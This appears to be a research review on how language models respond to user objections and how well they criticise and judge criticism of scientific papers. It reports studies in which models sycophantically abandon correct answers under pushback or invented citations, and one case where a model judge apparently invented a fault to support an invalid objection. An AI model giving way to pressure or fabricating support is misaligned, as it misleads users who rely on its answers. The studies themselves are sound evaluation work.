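Users usually give some reason for objecting. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on mathematics and medical questions with four levels of rebuttal. *FIGS* (2026), which proposes a different test of sycophancy, describes the levels as cumulative, starting with a plain contradiction and adding a claim of expertise, then a justification, and finally a made-up citation.

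The models went from wrong to right in 43.52% of all cases and from right to wrong in 14.66%. How often they accepted valid and invalid objections depends on how many of their first answers were wrong. If half were wrong, the models accepted 87% of the valid objections and 29% of the invalid ones. If 80% were wrong, they accepted 54% of the valid objections and 73% of the invalid ones, which would make them worse than chance at telling the two apart. We can't tell from the totals alone which case is closer to the truth.

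Of the kinds of rebuttal, plain contradictions produced the most changes from wrong answers to right ones, and rebuttals with invented citations produced the most changes from right to wrong. The citations apparently made bad objections more persuasive without making good ones more effective.

SycEval calls both kinds of change sycophancy. *FIGS* objects that this labels a warranted correction the same way as a surrender to pressure. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reuses the SycEval protocol with a simulated user that offers fabricated support even when pointing to the right answer. The objection is then valid but badly supported, and a model that accepts it may have recognised the right answer or believed the fabricated support.

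Plausible justifications for wrong answers can also mislead newer models. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) added wrong suggestions to probability problems. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus were among the best at solving the problems, but they became highly vulnerable to the suggestions when another model had written a justification for the wrong answer. Step-by-step reasoning gave no clear protection. Someone who asks one chatbot to write an objection and another to assess it may run into the same problem.

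### How much an opposing opinion should count

Disagreement from a reliable source is evidence even when it comes without an argument, and a model should weigh it according to probability theory. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) compared models with this standard in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*.

Researchers asked a model to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then showed it advice attributed to another language model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The advice agreed with the model's first answer, disagreed with it, or was blanked out. The other model didn't exist, so the researchers could vary its advice and accuracy freely. In half of the conditions, they showed the model its first answer, and in the others they hid it. They measured the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two options.

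Let p be the model's confidence in its first answer and a the adviser's stated accuracy. By Bayes' rule, the ideal confidence in the first answer after advice is

- opposing advice: p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a]
- agreeing advice: pa / [pa + (1 − p)(1 − a)].

If a model is 80% confident in its answer and the adviser is right 70% of the time, opposing advice should lower the model's confidence to 63%, and agreeing advice should raise it to 90%. Either way, the model should keep its answer.

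When Gemma 3 12B, the main model in the study, couldn't see its first answer, opposing advice moved its confidence an average of 2.58 times as far as it should have. For agreeing advice, the ratio was 1.095, close to the ideal of 1. In the example, the first ratio would lower the model's confidence from 80% to about 37%, so it would switch to the other answer.

An ideal reasoner switches only when the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. Gemma switched far more readily:

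| Adviser's stated accuracy | An ideal reasoner switches if its confidence is below | Gemma usually switched if its confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

The first row is the most striking because an adviser who is right half the time on a two-option question is no better than a coin toss and should have no influence.

Gemma favored its own answer when it could see it, switching after opposing advice 39.2% of the time, compared with 85.0% when the answer was hidden. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found a similar bias in six newer open models, which were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. In an ordinary chat, where the model sees both its answer and the objection, this bias partly offsets the tendency to give opposing advice too much weight.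 When Gemma could see its answer, its confidence after opposing advice was slightly too high on average, although it still gave the advice about twice the ideal weight.

A model can therefore be both stubborn and easily swayed, and which tendency is stronger may depend on details such as whether it can still see its earlier answer. The experiment reveals little about how models weigh arguments, because the imaginary adviser never gave one. It also differs from ordinary use in that users don't usually state how accurate they are.

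### Training models to accept as well as resist

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) compared ways of training models to respond to persuasion, including training them to hold their ground, an obvious remedy for sycophancy. The test was an equal mix of attempts to talk a model out of right answers and out of wrong ones. Models trained both to resist bad persuasion and to accept good persuasion had the best overall accuracy. Models trained only to resist did better against bad persuasion but largely lost the ability to accept good persuasion, so their overall scores fell. In general, training models only to accept persuasion had the reverse effect.

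The researchers also had a stronger Llama model discuss questions with a weaker one. The pair's accuracy depended on which model spoke first. Training on only one kind of persuasion didn't fix this, but after training on both kinds, the pair did well in either order.

Lee found the same trade-off when he altered a model's internal activity directly. One adjustment cut the share of right answers that Qwen3-4B gave up from 6.1% to zero, but it also cut the share of wrong answers that the model corrected from 13.8% to 1.5%. Accuracy stayed the same. Counting only lost right answers would have made the adjustment look completely successful. The model had to answer without reasoning in this test, and in Lee's other analyses, the tendencies to give up right answers and to correct wrong ones separated once models could reason.

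In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) found that prompting models to adopt a third-person perspective reduced sycophancy in debates by up to 63.8%. This makes models less likely to give way, but we would need to know how they respond to valid objections before calling it better judgement.

### Tests of current models

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. They replayed a question and the model's answer, added one line of pushback, and asked for the answer again. They also ran a control without the pushback, so they could subtract the answer changes that would have happened anyway.

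Huang and Zhang also tested six of the models on a task with known right answers. Each model had to follow a short procedure that repeatedly updated two numbers, then say how one of them compared with a threshold. The score was how much more often a model gave up wrong answers than right ones, so a model that always or never gave way would score zero.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 51.1 points when the user asserted the opposite answer with fair confidence, and 65.2 when the user expressed only mild doubt. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored −16.5 when the user asserted the opposite answer, so it was more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one. A simple count of changed answers would not have distinguished Sonnet's corrections from Haiku's switches away from right answers.

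The two models may have differed because Sonnet often redid the calculation when challenged, while Haiku mostly changed its answer without showing any work. Sonnet visibly recalculated in 15% of its replies when there was no pushback. Under four of the six polite forms of pushback, it did so in 70% to 91% of replies, and between 84.6% and 94.1% of those recalculations ended on the right answer. When the user asserted the opposite answer and Haiku's reply contained no calculation, Haiku accepted the user's answer 98% of the time.

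Sonnet could still be misled by reasoning presented as its own. The researchers replaced its answer with a full calculation that contained one planted error. In response to two expressions of doubt, Sonnet corrected the result in 57% and 38% of replies, while it abandoned a sound calculation in only 6% and 4%. It still changed wrong calculations far more often than sound ones, but it corrected a detailed wrong calculation less often than a bare wrong answer.

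How much a model shifts under one kind of pushback is a poor guide to how much it shifts under another. On 240 moral questions with no agreed right answer, models' shifts when the user stated an opinion were almost uncorrelated with their shifts when the user expressed doubt (average rank correlation −0.01). GPT-5 mini shifted by 38.1 points in response to an opinion and 4.7 in response to mild doubt, whereas Haiku shifted by 13.1 and 21.7. Most of the models ran with visible reasoning off or kept to a minimum, so they may do better in the settings people choose for hard problems.

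*SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) gave seven widely used assistants 600 multiple-choice items and measured whether they accepted correct suggestions and resisted incorrect ones. The assistants varied substantially, and those willing to change their answers were not necessarily good at choosing when to do so.

### Asking a model to judge your own objection

Suppose you have found what looks like a mistake in a model's answer, and you ask the model whether your objection is valid. It agrees. How much you can learn from this depends on how often it would have agreed if you had been wrong:

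odds that the objection is valid, after agreement = odds before × (share of valid objections accepted ÷ share of invalid objections accepted).

If you think your objection has a 50% chance of being valid, and the model accepts 90% of valid objections and 80% of invalid ones, its agreement raises that chance only to 53%. If it accepts just 10% of invalid ones, its agreement raises the chance to 90%. The old FlipFlop averages show how misleading a high acceptance rate can be. Claude 2 gave up wrong answers more than twice as often as GPT-4, but a changed answer from Claude 2 would raise the chance that your objection is valid from 50% to only 57%, compared with 74% for GPT-4.

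When a model accepts most objections, its disagreement is more informative than its agreement. If a model accepts 90% of valid objections and 80% of invalid ones, a rejection lowers the chance that you are right from 50% to 33%, while an acceptance raises it only to 53%.

You can roughly estimate how often the model accepts invalid objections by submitting some that you know are invalid. The user in the loan example could ask about the yearly compounding in one conversation and about the supposed failure to divide the rate by 365 in another, with the same wording and apparent conviction. If the model accepts both, its agreement about the compounding means little. The invalid objections should be plausible, because a model that rejects an absurd one may still accept a subtle one. Estimating a rate also takes more than one pair of objections.

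*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models appeared substantially more or less sycophantic depending on whether the user's input was framed as a question or an assertion. Asking the model how sure it is may not help much. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found that a model's stated confidence mainly reflects its readiness to commit to an answer. Asking the model to work out the disputed step again is more useful, because the user can then check the calculation.

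## Expert checks of the criticisms models make of scientific papers

Most of the experiments so far used questions with known answers, so researchers could tell who was right. A new scientific paper has no answer key, so an expert in the field has to read it and decide whether each objection is valid, which is slow and expensive. Many earlier studies instead compared whole reviews, for example by checking whether a model and a human reviewer gave a paper similar scores. But two reviewers can give the same score for different reasons, and both can be wrong.

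### Forty-five scientists and 2,960 objections

For their study of AI reviewers, Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 objections to 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The papers covered the physical, biological and health sciences, and the scientists rated objections to papers in their own subfields.

The human objections came from the journals' published first-round reviews, which the researchers split into separate points. The machine objections came from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which each reviewed the manuscript as it stood before peer review. The models worked as agents that could open files, run programs and search the web. They had the main text and any figures, supplementary material and code submitted with it. The researchers blocked the publishers' websites so that the models couldn't look up the human reviews. Each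 model wrote one review per paper, with at most five objections, and had to support each one with quotations.

For each paper, the scientists also named the best and worst human reviewer. The table gives averages across papers. The significance scores (from 0 to 2) cover only correct objections, and the evidence figures cover only correct objections that were at least marginally significant. The last column gives the share of all objections that were correct, highly significant and well supported.

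| Reviewer | Correct | Significance | Enough evidence | Passed all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

The Clever Hans effect can't account for these results, because no person chose among the models' objections before the scientists rated them. The scientists marked more than four in five of the objections correct. The true share of valid objections may be slightly higher, because the scientists also had to mark an objection incorrect if its wording was unclear.

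Still, the models made more mistakes than the best-rated human reviewers. GPT-5.2's objections were incorrect almost twice as often (13.8% against 7.7%), and Gemini's more than twice as often. But when the models' objections were correct, they mattered more. On the combined measure, GPT-5.2 clearly beat the best-rated humans. Claude and Gemini also beat them, but by margins small enough to be due to chance.

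A correctness rate above 80% also may not require much discernment. Even the worst-rated human reviewers reached 79.1%, which suggests that most plausible objections to a manuscript are correct.

A second scientist rated 908 of the objections and agreed with the first about correctness 85.8% of the time. Cohen's kappa was only 0.28, while Gwet's AC1 was 0.82, a gap typical of raters who approve nearly everything. Under kappa's formula, chance alone would produce about 80% agreement. If both scientists rejected objections equally often, these figures imply that when one called an objection incorrect, the other agreed only a little over a third of the time. A single verdict of "incorrect" is therefore unreliable, though the averages in the table can still be informative.

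The survey asked the scientists specifically about the AI reviewers, so they knew which reviews came from models. Their attitudes to AI could have influenced their ratings. *Nature* journals eventually published all 82 papers, and the ratings might have been different for weaker manuscripts. Those have more real faults, so a model might be right about them more often, or it might overlook the serious faults and list minor ones.

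### The limit of five objections

The models could raise at most five objections per review and averaged 4.2. The human reviewers had no limit and averaged 8.8, with one raising 72. Kim and colleagues describe the cap as a stricter bar for the models, but it may have helped them by favoring their most important objections. Human reviewers could add remarks on typos and style, which the rating scheme treats as only marginally significant, and such remarks lower the share of objections that pass all three tests.

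The cap also makes the share of objections that pass a poor guide to how much useful criticism an author receives. The best-rated humans' objections passed all three tests 544 times, and GPT-5.2's passed 259 times. Both totals count some objections twice because two scientists rated some papers. An author would have got about twice as many good objections from the best-rated human, but also many more that were less useful.

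The main study doesn't show whether the models would have stayed as accurate in longer reviews. In a follow-up, a model rated the objections instead of the scientists. When the researchers raised GPT-5.4's limit from five objections to fifteen, it made 7.4 per paper instead of 3.6, and the share that passed all three tests stayed at about 95%. GPT-5.4 stopped well short of the new limit, so it may have had some ability to leave out weak objections.

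OpenAIReview, another system, ran on Claude Opus 4.7 with no limit on the number of objections. It raised 18.6 per paper, and 58% passed. When the same model wrote at most five per paper in Kim and colleagues' own system, 71% passed. The two systems differ in other ways, so the limit may not be the only cause of the difference in pass rates.

### How far the reviewers overlapped

Kim and colleagues counted two objections as similar if they made the same criticism of the same part of a paper. If one reviewer says that Figure 2 lacks error bars and another dislikes its colours, their objections would not count as similar, because they criticise the same figure for different reasons. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to compare the 65,704 pairs of objections, after testing it on 164 pairs they had labelled by hand. It judged 92.7% of those test pairs correctly, and the researchers corrected the results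 for its error rate.

By this measure, about 3% of the pairs from two human reviewers were similar, compared with about 5% of the pairs from one human and one model and about 21% of the pairs from two models.

A single model raised 27% of a given human reviewer's objections, and another human reviewer raised 26%. Three models together raised 46%. For 83% of the human objections, the three models criticised the same part of the paper, so they often raised a different objection to the part the reviewer had criticised.

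The models did better on the strongest human objections, those that passed all three tests. One model raised 36% of these and three models together raised 59%, so a journal that replaced its human reviewers with all three models would have lost about two in five. These figures only partly measure recall because they leave out faults that the humans also missed.

About 26% of the models' objections were not similar to any that a human had raised, though the margin of error is wide (16% to 35%). Of these new objections, 82% were correct, compared with 84% of those that a human had also raised. The new objections were somewhat less likely to be highly significant.

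These new objections also help rule out the possibility that the models were only repeating human reviews they had memorized. The reviews were public, and the models may have seen some of them in training, which blocking the publishers' websites would not prevent. But memorized reviews would not explain the new objections, which were correct about as often.

Models raise the same objections as each other much more often than people do, and they also share errors. When a second model confirms a first model's criticism, their agreement should therefore count for less than agreement between two people who have not spoken to each other.

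### Field norms and missing passages

The scientists left 392 comments on particular strengths and weaknesses of the AI reviewers, 260 of them about weaknesses. The most common weakness, raised in 54 comments, was ignorance of a field's norms.

One of the papers described a particle physics experiment at CERN. The researchers used simulations to fix parts of a curve's shape, then fitted the curve to their data. GPT-5.2 objected that the paper did not list the fixed values, so outsiders couldn't reproduce the measurement. The expert agreed that the values were missing but called the objection irrelevant. CERN keeps such material internally, and physicists do not expect the researchers to publish it.

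This objection is correct if it claims only that the values were missing. If it claims that the paper should have included them, it is wrong by the field's standards, although someone who favours more open science could reasonably disagree with those standards. Another 46 comments were complaints about demands that were too harsh or outside a paper's scope. Many of the objections that drew these complaints were factually right and wrong only about how much the problem mattered.

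The models also drew 37 comments for claiming that something was missing when the paper contained it. Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a study of future air pollution in China had not corrected for its climate models' known tendency to underestimate fine particles in the air, especially in heavily polluted regions. The bias is real, but the objection was invalid because the paper had an equation and several lines of text on how the authors adjusted the climate models' figures to match measurements from 2012 to 2017.

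Kim and colleagues blame the models' limited working memory. When an agent has read more than it can hold at once, it summarises the material and can lose details. This is plausible, but the example alone does not establish it.

The person in the loop needs different knowledge to catch these two faults. Anyone with the air-pollution paper could search it for a correction and reject Claude's objection, even without knowing much about climate models. Another model, or the same one in a new conversation, might also do this. Searching the physics paper would not show that CERN does not publish such values, so the user would need to know the field or ask someone who does.

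### What models notice and what they neglect

The models were often better than people at tedious checking. The scientists praised the models' attention to statistics and methods in 45 comments, and their inspection of the authors' code in 28. GPT-5.2 compared the central formula in a quantum physics paper with the algorithm and the program, and found that readers couldn't tell which version the authors had used. No other reviewer had noticed this. The expert was impressed, and admitted to rarely reading code because it takes so long.

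*Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) describes a similar pattern on a smaller scale. The researchers had four versions of a Claude agent review 72 data-analysis projects by graduate students, then compared these reviews with ones by other students. The agents caught programming errors and invalid methods that people had often overlooked, but they were worse at interpreting results and applying subject knowledge. The agents and students found largely different problems.

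Newer models may have become better at finding details without learning which ones matter. Ghosh, Saim and Jiang (2026), in *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*, asked four models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to review papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. On average, 62% of the weaknesses the models listed drew at least partly on the appendix, where authors put supporting details, compared with 8.4% in human reviews from 2020 to 2023. GPT-5, an older model, used the appendix much less than the newest GPT models.

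The comparison is rough because the human reviews were of earlier papers, which may have had shorter appendices, and because models decided which section each weakness came from. Only 14% of the models' weaknesses came from the appendix alone, so most of the rest also concerned the main text. The study also did not test whether the weaknesses were valid. An objection to something in the appendix can be correct, but a long list of such objections may make a sound paper look weak to an author or editor.

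### A checker for mistakes with a clear answer

Disputes over norms and importance matter less if a reviewer looks only for mistakes with a clear right answer. For *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a GPT-5 checker for errors such as wrong calculations, invalid proofs and tables that contradict the text. It did not assess novelty, writing quality or the choice of experiments. One copy of GPT-5 listed possible mistakes, and a second copy checked each one and removed those it classified as false alarms.

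The researchers ran the checker on 2,500 published papers from ICLR, NeurIPS and TMLR, three leading venues for machine learning research. It reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of the papers. One paper gave the number of steps run in a procedure as 500 in the text and 1,000 in a table.

To measure precision, the researchers reviewed all 316 mistakes that the checker had reported in 60 papers. They confirmed 263, or 83.2%. The second copy of GPT-5 had already removed some reports, so 83.2% is the precision of a model critic and a model judge working together without a person. It doesn't show how many valid or false reports the second copy removed.

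The researchers were evaluating their own tool, which may have made them lenient. They also chose the 60 papers from those in which the checker had reported at least one potentially serious mistake, so its precision could differ on the other papers.

Some of the confirmed mistakes were serious. In one paper, the checker flagged a step in a proof as invalid. The human reviewer then constructed a counterexample showing that the theorem itself was false as stated. The model's objection was valid, but the reviewer supplied the strongest evidence for it, a witness of the kind Marro and colleagues require.

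False alarms often had simple causes. One paper clearly defined *Z* as a list of probabilities, but the checker marked this as wrong, probably because researchers usually use that letter for something else. In another case, the software that converted the paper to text dropped a square root sign, so the checker flagged an error that was in the converted text but not in the paper. Bianchi and colleagues found such conversion errors fairly easy to spot from the checker's explanations.

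To measure recall, the researchers planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers. The checker found 60.0% of them. It did best on mathematical errors (66.7%) and worst on wrong references to equations, tables or figures (53.8%). Its reports are usually right, but a clean report doesn't mean a paper is free of mistakes. The planted errors may also have been easier or harder to find than the ones authors make by accident.

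The checker was less reliable at correcting mistakes. It suggested corrections for 207 of the 240 confirmed mistakes, and 157 of those corrections were right. According to the abstract, it can correct 75.8% of the mistakes it identifies, but that figure excludes the 33 for which it suggested nothing. Including them lowers the figure to about 65%.

### Errors planted in clinical trials

Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California and his colleagues reported a much higher detection rate in a preprint posted on medRxiv in October 2026. They extended a 2008 experiment in which 607 human reviewers assessed three reports of clinical trials. The original researchers had planted methodological errors in the reports, such as flaws in how the trial assigned patients to groups, without telling the reviewers. According to Geekweek, a Polish technology site, the reviewers found 27% of the errors.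 Claude Opus 5.5 found 96%, and the weakest of the 15 models tested found more than half.

The models might have read about the old experiment during training, so Rust's team also tested them, without internet access, on 58 trials published in 2026, mostly after the models' training had ended. Opus 5.5 found 99% of the errors in this set, so memory of the 2008 papers can't explain its success.

The comparison with people is less secure. Nobody had told the reviewers in 2008 to list every error, and many may have stopped once they found one serious enough to reject the paper, which would be sensible if their job was to advise an editor. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told *Science* that comparing the averages was somewhat unfair because a language model doesn't stop looking. The models also benefited from modern guidelines for clinical trials, some of which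 were not yet in common use in 2008. The models found nearly all the planted errors, but the experiment doesn't show how many a person would find if asked for a complete list.

Detection rates alone are also weak evidence of judgement. Гоменюк (2026) explains in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* that the errors were of 14 types and that two other models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, scored the reviews against a fixed answer key. A reviewer that accused every paper of all 14 errors would get a perfect score against such a key.

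Rust's team also gave the models unaltered papers, which should expose a reviewer that objects to everything. The models reported faults in 14% to 29% of cases, so they evidently did not object to everything, but the figure is hard to interpret because Geekweek does not specify what counts as a case. If a case is a whole paper, the models found no fault with most of the sound papers, but if it is one possible error in one paper, false alarms could be common.

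Suppose an error occurs in 10 of 100 papers, and a model reports it in 96% of the papers that have it and 20% of those that don't. The model will make about 10 correct reports and 18 false ones, so only about 35% of its reports will be valid. Errors are usually rarer in real submissions than in papers that researchers have deliberately spoiled, so a model with a good detection rate can still have poor precision on real submissions.

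But some of the apparent false alarms may have been valid. The unaltered papers included work from leading medical journals, and the models most often complained that the results did not support the conclusions strongly enough, which can be true of a published paper. Experts would have to check those complaints before anyone could calculate a real false-alarm rate.

Planted errors also differ from the ones that survive ordinary checking. Clinical trials follow strict rules, which makes departures from those rules easier to find. Bianchi and colleagues' test, which found 60% recall, used an older model but also covered a wider range of mistakes. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* instead uses 91 real errors from 83 published papers. Each error was serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction, and the researchers confirmed them with the papers' authors and human annotators. This kind of test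 is closer to a reviewer's work, but it still can't measure precision unless someone checks the other objections a model raises.

### When judges prefer the model's review

In 2026, Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard compared the quality of human and AI reviews, using human reviews from rapidPeer, a service that pays academics to review drafts before submission to a journal. Times Higher Education reported that they took 134 human reviews of 124 papers and had Claude Opus write an equivalent review for each one. GPT-5.5 then judged the pairs by the criteria rapidPeer gives its reviewers. Three former editors of leading journals also judged ten randomly chosen pairs.

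GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review in every pair, and the editors preferred it in 87% of their judgements. If each editor judged all ten pairs, that is 26 of 30. The AI reviews also had higher average ratings in all seven areas the study assessed, including methods, theory and the identification of weaknesses. Wishful thinking is unlikely to explain these results, because King and Worthington run a human reviewing service and King had expected to find a good justification for human reviewing.

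Musgrave, a political scientist, published several objections to the study. The most important is that the judges did not have the papers, so they could assess how thorough and clear a review was but couldn't check its claims against the work it criticised. He also argues that the study did not test whether the judges preferred the AI reviews for their content or their style. In his view, the criteria favoured complete coverage, whereas a good human reviewer concentrates on the few points that matter most. Finally, he thinks King and Worthington drew too broad a conclusion from a limited sample when they wrote that AI reviewing now "dominates".

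Musgrave had read the paper and formed his own opinion, but he also had Claude Opus 5.5 review it, and he credits that review with some of these points. The model raised objections, and Musgrave, who knew the field, decided which to publish. His article is a small example of how hard it is to separate the model's contribution from the human's.

The missing papers make it hard to know whether the objections were valid. For example, Claude complained that the air-pollution study had ignored a known bias in climate models. Claude named a specific problem, quoted the paper, cited other research and explained why the bias matters, so a judge without the paper would have good reason to think well of the criticism. But the study had corrected for the bias. Claude missed the correction, and a judge would have to look at the paper to find it.

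The style of AI reviews may make this worse. Yang, Thelwall and He (2026), in *Beyond Human-Likeness*, compared human and AI reviews of ICLR papers and found that the AI reviews set out their arguments more explicitly and connected more parts of a paper. Human reviewers more often questioned a paper's broader framing and suggested how to revise it. A judge who sees only the reviews may take explicit reasoning as a sign of sound reasoning, even though invalid objections can be just as well organised.

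The editors' verdicts are evidence against the explanation that GPT-5.5 simply liked text written by a model. But polished writing can impress people too. To test for this, researchers could have a model rewrite the human reviews in its own style without changing their objections, then repeat the comparison. If the preference for the AI reviews shrank, style would account for part of it.

Even a judge who has read the paper may prefer a review with more invalid objections. Suppose one review makes two valid objections and another makes six valid and three invalid ones. An author might choose the second because it identifies more real faults, despite the time wasted on the invalid objections. That preference would be reasonable, but it would not show that a third of the second review's objections were invalid.

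Kim and colleagues' scientists, who did have the papers, judged GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the best human one in 48.6% of cases, although a smaller share of its objections was correct. That is well below the 87% from King and Worthington's editors. We can't say how much of the difference comes from access to the papers, because the two studies used different models and papers, and the best of several human reviews is a higher standard than a single one. Experts could find out by checking each objection in King and Worthington's 134 pairs with access to the papers.

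## Tests of models as judges of other reviewers' criticisms

The scientists who rated the reviews of 82 papers spent 469 hours on the task. If a model could sort the objections instead, authors and editors would need much less help from experts. Testing this is also the most direct way to find out whether models can tell valid criticism from nonsense, because the model is given a paper and an objection and only has to judge whether the objection is valid, not find or repair a fault itself.

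### Three models and 908 objections

Kim and colleagues ran this test on the 27 papers for which two scientists had independently rated every objection. Human reviewers had written 568 of the 908 objections and models had written 340. The judges were Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each working as an agent with much the same access to files and the web as the AI reviewers had. Like the scientists, each judge rated every objection to a paper for correctness, significance and evidence. Its instructions were to argue against its own verdict before settling on one, and not to guess from the style whether a person or a model had written an objection.

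Claude agreed with the first scientist about correctness 87.9% of the time, slightly more often than the second scientist did (85.8%). GPT-5.4 reached 82.0% and Gemini 81.5%. Kim and colleagues conclude that the models come close to human agreement, so they use a model judge in their benchmark.

These figures are less impressive than they look because the scientists accepted most of the objections. Both accepted 743, both rejected 36, and they disagreed about 129. A judge that accepted every objection would match both scientists on the 743 and one of them on each of the 129, for an average agreement of 88.9%. By the same measure, Claude reached 86.6% and the other two models 82.2%. The scientists also agreed with each other less than 88.9% of the time, so the measure is a poor test of anyone's ability to spot an invalid objection.

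The 779 objections on which the scientists agreed are a better test. The agreement rates imply that Claude contradicted both scientists on about 57 of these, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini on about 97 each. Accepting every objection would have contradicted both scientists on only 36.

Calculating a judge's balanced accuracy requires separate error counts for valid and invalid objections. Kim and colleagues give these only for GPT-5.4, which wrongly rejected 41 valid objections and wrongly accepted 13 invalid ones. These add up to 54 errors, but the total is 97. Since there were only 36 invalid objections, at least 61 of the 97 errors must be wrong rejections, so the count of 41 appears to be incomplete. The table shows GPT-5.4's results with both 41 and 84 wrong rejections, assuming that the count of 13 wrong acceptances is right.

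| Judge | Valid objections accepted (of 743) | Invalid objections rejected (of 36) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 95.4% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4, 54 errors | 94.5% | 63.9% | 93.1% | 79% |
| GPT-5.4, 97 errors | 88.7% | 63.9% | 87.5% | 76% |

On either count, GPT-5.4 is less accurate than a judge that accepts every objection. But its balanced accuracy is far above 50%, so it can tell valid objections from invalid ones better than chance. There are so few invalid objections, though, that each one changes the balanced accuracy by 1.4 points.

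Its rejections were nevertheless wrong more often than right. Both scientists had also rejected only 23 of the 64 objections it rejected on the first count, and 23 of the 107 on the second. Claude's balanced accuracy can't be calculated, but even if it caught all 36 invalid objections, its 57 errors were then all rejections of valid ones, so at most 39% of its rejections were right.

This is partly because invalid objections were so rare. If half the objections had been invalid and GPT-5.4 had kept the same rates, between 85% and 92% of its rejections would have been right. The same judge could therefore help sort a careless reviewer's objections, even if it could do harm when sorting a good reviewer's.

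### How firm the experts' verdicts are

When one scientist rejected a model's objection, the other did too 54% of the time, compared with 20% for human objections. Both scientists rejected only 11 human objections, so the test has too few that are known to be invalid to measure how well a model recognises them.

A model might still be useful as a judge if it could identify when to ask a person. Kim and colleagues had the models predict the two scientists' combined verdict from ten possible outcomes, such as "both accept it but disagree about its importance". Claude predicted 44.3% of the outcomes correctly, GPT-5.4 30.1% and Gemini 29.0%. Only Claude did better than always choosing the most common outcome, which would have been right 32.8% of the time. The paper compares the models with random guessing, which would have been right 10% of the time.

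GPT-5.4 tended to predict that the scientists would agree when it had found a fact in the paper that answered part of an objection, and that they would disagree when the objection depended on a judgement about methods. But the scientists often agreed about methods because they shared the standards of their field.

Asking several models is unlikely to solve this, because their verdicts are similar. The three judges agreed with each other about correctness 88.8% to 92.0% of the time. On significance, they agreed with each other 85% to 89% of the time, but with the scientists only 54% to 65%. Kim and colleagues point out that there is no evidence on whether the models' shared standard is better or worse than the scientists'.

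### Technical wording and informal wording

Kim and colleagues read through GPT-5.4's errors. Models had written 10 of the 13 invalid objections that it accepted, and these tended to use precise technical language. In one paper, the researchers estimated how absolute quantities varied together, using data that gave only relative quantities. Gemini objected that this was "mathematically impossible" because of an identifiability problem, meaning that different absolute quantities can produce the same proportions. The problem is real, and GPT-5.4 accepted the objection, but both scientists rejected it because the paper's method corrected for the problem.

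GPT-5.4 also accepted Claude's claim that the air-pollution study had not corrected for a known bias in climate models, although it had the paper and could have found the correction. It cited figures that didn't match and a confidence interval with its ends reversed, which had nothing to do with that bias. Kim and colleagues think it made up a fault to fit the technical tone of the objection. GPT-5.4 may also have confused two objections, since it judged all the objections to a paper in one conversation.

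GPT-5.4's wrong rejections followed a different pattern, in which it treated a partial answer in the paper as a complete answer to the objection. For example, one human reviewer complained that a paper had no ablation study, an experiment that removes one component at a time to see what each contributes. GPT-5.4 replied that the paper compared several versions of its system. Both scientists accepted the objection because those comparisons didn't isolate each component's contribution.

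Human reviewers wrote 29 of the 41 valid objections that GPT-5.4 rejected, and often worded them loosely. One wrote "no really" about whether a study was reproducible, then asked for more discussion of its small dataset. The scientists accepted this objection, but GPT-5.4 rejected it on the grounds that a small sample has nothing to do with reproducibility and that the reviewer had named no missing method or code.

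Some of these rejections are defensible. Another reviewer wrote that the main text didn't refer to several of the figures. GPT-5.4 found that the text cited all six and rejected the objection. The scientists accepted the objection because they took the reviewer to mean that the text didn't discuss the figures properly. That reading is generous, especially since their instructions were to mark an objection incorrect if they had even slight doubts. If an objection is valid only when the alleged fault exists, GPT-5.4 was right to reject this one.

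Kim and colleagues conclude from these errors that GPT-5.4 was stricter with people and more lenient with models, and they call the difference statistically meaningful. The error counts don't establish this, because they mostly reflect who wrote the objections. People wrote 63% of the valid objections, so an unbiased judge would be expected to make about 26 of its 41 wrong rejections on human work, and GPT-5.4 made 29. Models wrote 25 of the 36 invalid objections, so about 9 of the 13 wrong acceptances would be expected to be theirs, and 10 were. These differences are small enough to be chance.

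### GPT-5.4 as a filter

Another part of the study gives better evidence of a bias. For 53 papers, Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.4 remove every objection that it predicted would fail on correctness, significance or evidence. The next table shows what GPT-5.4 removed, calculated from the paper's averages. "Useful" objections are those that the scientists judged to pass all three tests.

| Reviewers | Useful objections kept | Other objections kept | Useful share before filtering | Useful share after filtering |
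|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three humans | 58% | 36% | 43% | 55% |
| Three models | 79% | 67% | 59% | 63% |

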